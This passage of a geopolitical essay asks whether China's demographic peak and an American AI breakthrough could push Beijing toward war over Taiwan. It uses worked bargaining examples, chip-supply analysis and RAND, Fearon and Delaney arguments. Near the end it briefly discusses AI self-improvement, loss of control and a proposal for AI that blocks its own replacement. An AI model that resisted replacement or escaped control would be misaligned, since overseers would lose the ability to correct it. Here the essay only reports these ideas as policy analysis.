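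Elder care is the hardest part to automate, and it matters so much because each worker will have to support more elderly people. If one elderly person's pension and care cost 30% of what a worker produces, Rhodium's ratios imply that the burden on each worker would rise from about 7% of output in 2024 (30 ÷ 4.4 workers per elderly person) to about 11% in 2035 (30 ÷ 2.8).

If the cost of supporting an elderly person stayed fixed, output per worker would need to rise by only about 4% over those 11 years to cover the difference. But pensions and carers' wages tend to rise with everyone else's pay, and when they do, higher productivity in car factories doesn't shrink the burden. Holding it at 7% would take cheaper care or less generous pensions as well as more productive factories, because the cost of supporting each elderly person would have to fall by 36% relative to what a worker produces.

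More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, according to VandeHei, who thinks the country's ageing population is part of the reason. He also cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, so electricity is unlikely to hold AI back there. He argues that if Chinese models and chips caught up, China would be better placed than the United States to use them.

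There is much less evidence that any of this is reviving growth. Speakers at the Davos panel expected AI to add $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with about a quarter going to China. China's share would be about $3.75 trillion, roughly a sixth of its present output. Since China now produces about 17% of world output, a 25% share of the gains would also raise its relative power. But JPMorganChase finds that the productivity gains meant to justify AI investment have not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. AI would have to add about two percentage points to China's annual growth until 2050 to offset the drag that the IMF expects from ageing.

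AI might strengthen China's armed forces sooner than it revives the economy. The Chinese firm DJI alone has more than 70% of the world's commercial drone market, and the PLA is building AI into autonomous systems and operational planning. An army that uses more machines needs fewer recruits. AI could therefore postpone China's military peak even if its economic peak has already passed.

### Limits of the remedy

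Automation could ease one cause of conflict but aggravate another. Robots don't buy the goods they make, and Chinese consumers already buy too little, so most of the extra output would have to be exported. If foreign governments responded by closing their markets, they would create one of Beckley's conditions for violent expansion.

Another difficulty is that AI may worsen youth unemployment before it makes up for missing workers. VandeHei puts the rate at 19%, even though the workforce is shrinking. AI can already do much of what new graduates do, while the coming shortages will include carers. Di expects science and engineering graduates in China to suffer most, and doubts that enough new jobs will replace the old ones. The government is also worried, and its five-year plan includes retraining, help for people who lose work, and monitoring of AI's effects on employment. If officials slow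 automation to protect jobs, they will also slow the gains from AI.

Debt limits how much more local governments can invest, and they have not always invested well. *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism*, a Jamestown Foundation article, quotes Xi complaining in July 2025 that officials always propose AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asking whether every province should be developing them. The article also reports doubts among the Chinese elite that AI will deliver any growth.

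Scarce computing power limits adoption as well as research. Running AI agents in every office would take chips every working day, so China could have good enough models and still be unable to use them as widely as it plans. In that case, ministries might meet the 90% target by counting any firm that uses a chatbot.

American workers will also have AI, so it will delay the peak of China's relative power only if China gains more from it than the United States does, perhaps because China has more factories to automate and a worse labor shortage. If AI raised output by the same proportion in both countries, China would be richer but no stronger relative to the United States.

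Xi may nonetheless believe that AI can offset China's decline. Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin think tank MERICS, introducing Di's essay, describes his faith that AI can fix all the country's problems as no less "messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati warns that embracing AI does not guarantee success. For the peaking-China thesis, what Xi believes matters more over the next few years than whether he is right.

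### What each combination of beliefs implies

Chinese leaders have a reason to hurry if they expect the United States to gain a lasting monopoly on AI, but they have a reason to wait if they expect to copy American advances quickly. If they think AI will revive China's growth, they do not believe China is peaking, so they lack the motive the thesis depends on.

The earlier invented numbers show how these beliefs interact. As before, no credible deal is left once China expects its 50% chance of winning to fall by more than 30 points, and r is the probability of an American breakthrough. This time the breakthrough cuts China's chance to 10% only if China cannot copy it in time. Let c be the probability that China does copy it in time, and q the probability of a breakthrough that China fails to copy:

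q = r(1 − c)

Without such a breakthrough, China's later chance might be 40% if AI does nothing to stop its slow decline, 50% if AI offsets the decline, and 60% if AI makes China stronger than it is today.

| China's belief about its own AI | Expected fall in its chance of winning | q at which no credible deal is left |
|---|---|---|
| It does not help | 10 + 30q | above 2/3 |
| It offsets decline | 40q | above 3/4 |
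| It raises China's power | 50q − 10 | above 4/5 |

The expected fall depends heavily on whether China could copy the breakthrough. If Beijing were certain of an American breakthrough but gave itself an even chance of copying it, q would be 1/2. The expected fall would be 25 points even if AI did nothing for China, which still leaves room for a deal. If Beijing instead thought the breakthrough was only 50% likely, with the same chance of copying it, q would be 1/4. The expected fall would then be 17.5 points if AI did not help China, and 2.5 points if it raised China's power.

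American measures to prevent copying raise q. Suppose they cut China's chance of copying in time from 50% to 25%, and Chinese leaders came to think a breakthrough 90% likely. Then q would be 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, just past the threshold in the first row. Neither change would be enough alone. This is how Beijing could go from patient to hasty, and both changes are possible within a few years.

Beliefs about whether a breakthrough is coming and whether AI could offset decline are also connected. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to rescue a shrinking country can hardly be sure that it won't also make the United States far stronger. Seeing AI as something like electricity avoids this problem, because it implies moderate benefits that every country eventually shares. This is the least alarming combination of beliefs for Beijing and, as far as outsiders can tell, close to the official view.

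Copying also weakens Beijing's motive to stop American AI progress. If China improves its models by learning from American ones, stopping that progress would slow its own.

Hope in AI could delay the danger without removing it. Beijing has set targets for AI adoption by 2027 and 2030, so its leaders will see whether AI is spreading and whether growth is following. If AI spreads and the economy keeps slowing, they will have to accept a decline they had counted on AI to prevent, and their navy will probably be stronger by then than it is today.

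## Whether a war over Taiwan would solve Beijing's problem

Even a Chinese leader who expected an American breakthrough would have reason to attack Taiwan only if war left China better off than waiting. A war could help by slowing American AI, or by seizing the island before AI made that impossible. Slowing American AI would be harder than it looks, and seizing the island would help only if China could keep it.

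### When states attack to stop a rival

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the race to AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They draw on three scenarios for how that temptation might lead to fighting and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

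A study quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* sets out a framework with four variables. Leaders are more likely to attack a rival if they expect a large shift in power, think force would prevent it, expect to lose little by using force, and believe the rival will otherwise attack or bully them once it is stronger. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Chinese officials mostly describe AI in this slower way, so under this framework the risk of Beijing attacking is toward the lower end.

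Burdette and Demelash think a state is less likely to go to war to prevent an AI monopoly than to keep one, which counts against the idea that AI will push Beijing into war. The United States is ahead, so a war to keep a monopoly would most likely be an American attack on China's AI programme, while a Chinese attack would be an attempt to prevent one. One probable reason for the difference is that the leading state would be protecting something it already had, while its rival would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast.

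Unlike an attack on an AI programme, a war over Taiwan would give Beijing the island as well as any delay to American AI. If Chinese leaders agreed that a United States with AGI would be the more likely attacker, they would have more reason to fear the years after a breakthrough.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that either power would start a war over the other's AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. This could change if one side's systems were plainly improving themselves, since governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

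Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would add to existing tensions, making a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. This path to war seems more plausible than a deliberate decision to fight over AI, because the crisis could start for the usual political reasons and AI would only have to make each side less willing to back down.

### How far a chip cutoff would slow American AI

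If China attacked Taiwan to stop an American AI breakthrough, it would cut off TSMC's future chips, but American data centres would keep running the chips they already had.

If the United States started with seven times China's computing power, as Dan Wang estimates, and added no more, China would still need almost four years to catch up. This assumes that China's own stock would keep growing by about two-thirds a year, roughly the rate the Institute for Progress expects up to the end of 2027 without rented chips. In the meantime, American laboratories would keep improving their software and could move chips from serving customers to research. Some chips would fail and nobody could replace them, but the American lead would shrink only slowly.

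Beijing might settle for delaying the breakthrough by a year or two, but how long a war could delay it depends on when it would otherwise have come. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, American companies will do most of that work on chips they already have, and a war next year would come too late to prevent it. If the breakthrough takes until the mid-2030s and needs many times more computing power, an attack in the late 2020s could set it back by years. But a longer wait also gives American companies more time to find chips elsewhere. The denial motive is therefore strongest if Beijing expects the breakthrough around 2029 or 2030, soon enough that American companies could not yet replace Taiwan's chips and late enough that they would still need many more.

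TSMC's Arizona plant makes chips for Nvidia's processors but has relied on Taiwan to package them. TSMC plans to build packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona too. In August 2025 it was reportedly speeding up construction, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expected this dependence on Taiwan to last until about 2030.

If war came before the packaging plants opened, Arizona's factories would at first make chips that nobody could package. An emergency programme could probably set up packaging faster than a new chip factory, which takes years to build and staff. The effects of losing TSMC's researchers might last longer. Arizona's factories could keep making their existing chips but would struggle to move to better ones.

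A war that delayed American AI would also slow China's own progress, since China too uses Taiwanese chips and learns from American models. The fighting might wreck TSMC's factories, and China would struggle to run even undamaged ones without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

Beijing might accept its own losses from a war if the United States lost more. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compares such a trade to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. But the United States already has so many chips installed that its loss might take years to exceed China's.

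China's losses outside AI would be larger, because a war would also endanger its export markets and its imports of food and energy.

### Adding the effect of war to the example

The earlier worked example assumed that a war would spare China the whole loss from an American breakthrough. Let h be the share of that loss that a war prevents, so the earlier example assumed h = 1.

As before, the stake is 100, peace saves 30, and r is the probability of a breakthrough. If China waits, slow decline costs it 10 points and American AI is expected to cost it another 30r. By fighting now, it avoids

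10 + 30rh

A credible deal remains possible unless this figure is above 30, which requires rh to be more than two-thirds.

| Share of the AI loss that war prevents (h) | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.75 | 15.6 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 21.25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 21.25 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 40 |

If a war would prevent only half the loss, the result is 25 even if the breakthrough is certain, and a deal is still possible. A deal is ruled out only if Beijing is confident both that the breakthrough is coming and that war would spare it most of the damage. A leader who put both r and h at 0.8 would have rh = 0.64, just short of the threshold.

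This replaces China's bonus of 10 in the earlier example, which assumed that China would succeed in cutting off American chips. If a war would stop only TSMC's factories, h is probably well below two-thirds for the next few years because of the chips already installed.

China could try to raise h by attacking American AI directly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists the possible steps in order of severity: cyberattacks, deniable sabotage of data centres, killing researchers, firing conventional missiles, and setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

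Such attacks would also greatly increase the losses from the war. If each side's losses rose from 15 to 25, a deal would remain possible even if the breakthrough were certain and h were equal to 1.

### Whether a conquest would last

Suppose instead that Beijing wants only Taiwan, and that if China took the island in 2027, it would keep Taiwan permanently, whatever American laboratories built in 2028. Then h equals 1, even if the war does nothing to slow American AI. The timing motive is therefore harder to dismiss than the denial motive, but it still requires an army that can win now, and Xi may not think he has one.

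In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that AGI will probably favour the defence once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross ground in the open and AGI would help defenders find and hit them. If so, whoever holds Taiwan when the technology spreads will be better placed to keep it, which strengthens the timing motive.

But if American AI could put Taiwan out of China's reach, it might also help the United States retake the island or make holding it unbearable for China. If a breakthrough is certain and Beijing sees a one-in-four chance of later having to give up Taiwan, its chance of winning and keeping the island by attacking now is 50% × 0.75 = 37.5%, compared with a 10% chance of winning if it waits. The 27.5-point gap is again too small to rule out a deal, as it would be with any chance of reversal above one in five.

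Fearon's main argument bears on how likely such a reversal is. He doubts that AGI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons, which let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To escape this threat, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

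A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The other side could make it harder with decoys, random movements and communications cut off from outside networks. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country instead. Fearon thinks only something like mass mind control would give the attacker real confidence.

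If Fearon is right, Taiwan would be fairly safe from American reconquest once China had taken it, which supports the timing motive. But China would also have much less to fear from an American breakthrough, because a United States with AGI could not safely invade China, and China could resist American demands on truly vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more can outbid one with better conventional forces. Beijing probably cares more about Taiwan than Washington does, so an American lead in AI might not reduce China's later chance of prevailing to the 10% in the worked example. If China's nuclear weapons kept that chance at 20% or more, a credible deal would remain possible whatever American AI could do.

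Fearon does think AGI could change the outcome in Taiwan itself, because the first country to use it well might be able to seize or defend "marginal territory valued for nationalist reasons". In one of his examples, China uses AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. China therefore has a reason to wait if it expects to use military AI better than the United States, and to hurry if it expects the reverse.

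Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also assumes that a threatened state has time to respond. If AI improved an enemy's ability to find submarines faster than China could hide them, Beijing might feel exposed for several years. Fearon accepts that the race to restore deterrence could be dangerous. His case is persuasive over a longer period, because keeping a few weapons hidden is much easier than finding every one.

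### What leaders might wrongly believe

A state might still attack because it feared a capability that nobody could build. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on leaders' beliefs and expectations about it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

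But Mueller thinks a war requires a failure of deterrence as well as a motive. Leaders must decide that force is a good way to deal with their fear. He expects large wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Small or deniable attacks look safer and are harder to prevent. A mistaken belief about American AI is therefore more likely to lead to hacking or sabotage than to a landing on Taiwan, although a small attack could grow into a larger one.

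RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the summary of a paper on preventive attacks, notes that uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or make leaders reluctant to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. AI could also mislead both sides about who would win. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computer systems.

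Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AGI will help it militarily. He admits that Washington has little control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. Clark, a co-founder of one of those companies, sees a dilemma for anyone advising governments. Leaders ought to understand how powerful AI may become, but according to RAND, the leaders who believe most strongly in its power are also the most likely to attack.

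Sarah Kreps argues that a short, open race would be safer than a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got. A short race may reduce misjudgements in general. It would also give Beijing less time to prepare an invasion of Taiwan, but it would leave less time for talks.

### Cheaper options than an invasion

Beijing has several ways to respond to an American lead that cost less than an invasion, and they suit different aims.

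A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports without a landing. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its factories might have to close even if China never fired at them. Beijing could also lift the blockade in return for concessions. But China would not gain control of the island unless Taiwan gave in, so a blockade serves the denial motive better than the timing motive. It would also give the United States time to respond, and a clash at sea could still start the war Beijing was trying to avoid.

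Espionage would require far fewer resources than a war. Mueller thinks China may be content to let Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and then put it to better use. In that case, an attack on American AI would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI developed by a private company. Delaney similarly thinks that if China could keep stealing American models even while those models were rapidly improving themselves, the United States might never build a decisive lead. But China has fewer chips, so it could run fewer copies of a stolen model.

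Cyberattacks and sabotage could slow American AI at some risk of retaliation. Delaney guesses that there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that Washington would then back down at 60%. This implies a 42% chance that China would both expect the loss and set American AI back, and about a 25% chance that Washington would also back down. The 42% figure and RAND's low probability of war could both be right if China were fairly likely to sabotage American AI but very unlikely to go to war over it. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and considers the milder steps much more likely.

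Export controls on minerals let Beijing put pressure on American industry without using force. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see Beijing's use of controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is more willing to escalate, but they warn that this leverage may fade. Beijing has good reason to use it before risking a war, and it can offer to relax the controls in return for chips.

Negotiation could address the breakthrough itself. Delaney reasons that if China were frightened enough of superintelligence to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Each side would need a way to verify the other's compliance, since a secret project could bring a huge advantage. Washington would also have to give up some of its lead, which it has shown little desire to do. But Trump and Xi agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence, where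 the two sides could at least discuss such a deal.

China can combine most of these options and abandon any that fail. An invasion would rule out several of them, because American companies would cut their remaining ties with China and Washington would have little left to offer in talks. Beijing has good reason to try these options before invading, unless it thinks a breakthrough is both close and impossible to copy.

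### Proposals to reduce the pressure

The best-known proposal relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to disable any rival project that seems about to achieve a monopoly on advanced AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope the threat will keep any country from seeking such a monopoly.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. They also wouldn't know when to strike, because AI has no obvious point at which it becomes too dangerous to tolerate. Two countries watching each other for that point could easily start a war by mistake. The first objection is less reassuring in Taiwan's case, because many of the factories that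 American AI depends on are there, within easy range of Chinese missiles.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its computing systems and wider society harder to disrupt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so neither side should face a single moment when it must act or lose. METR reported faster progress this year, which makes that assumption less likely to hold.

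*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and would develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. An opponent has less reason to attack if an attack cannot achieve much. The idea comes from measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

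In the worked example, resilience lowers h. Spreading data centres over many sites would help against direct attacks, but reducing the temptation to attack Taiwan would require chip factories and packaging plants elsewhere, and Beijing might want to act before these were built. Stockpiling finished chips would have less of this drawback, because each chip would reduce the value of an attack as soon as it arrived.

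Resilience does much less to solve the commitment problem, and may make it worse. If China could damage American AI, it would have some means of punishing the United States for breaking a promise. As American data centres became harder to attack, the United States would lose that incentive to keep its word. Mueller recognises the conflict between protecting AI and leaving it vulnerable to reassure a rival. He doubts that the United States could easily leave its AI vulnerable on purpose, since private companies own most of the American industry.

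Mazarr's pledges have a different limitation, because even with a promise not to attack Chinese AI, Beijing would not know what the United States intended to do about Taiwan once it had AGI. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that the United States could make before gaining a decisive advantage and that would still bind it afterwards.

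Delaney suggests one possible exception: training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to replace them with systems that lack this rule. This might bind later presidents more firmly than a treaty. But China would need some way to check the systems, and Washington may not want to accept such a strong constraint. The rule would also protect the government in Beijing, but it would not settle who governs Taiwan.

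Shared dangers may offer a better basis for agreement than promises about power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model of the race that includes risks such as misuse and loss of control. Those risks could create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of dangerous AI. Such an agreement would ease the commitment problem only if it also slowed the American gain in power, for instance by requiring both countries to test their systems longer before using them.

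Of the possible assurances, Beijing is most likely to trust its own nuclear force, because it does not depend on an American promise. A secure arsenal would limit what Washington could demand after an AI breakthrough, and so give China less reason to fight before one. But it could also make Beijing more willing to attack Taiwan, if Chinese leaders thought the risk of nuclear war would keep the United States out.
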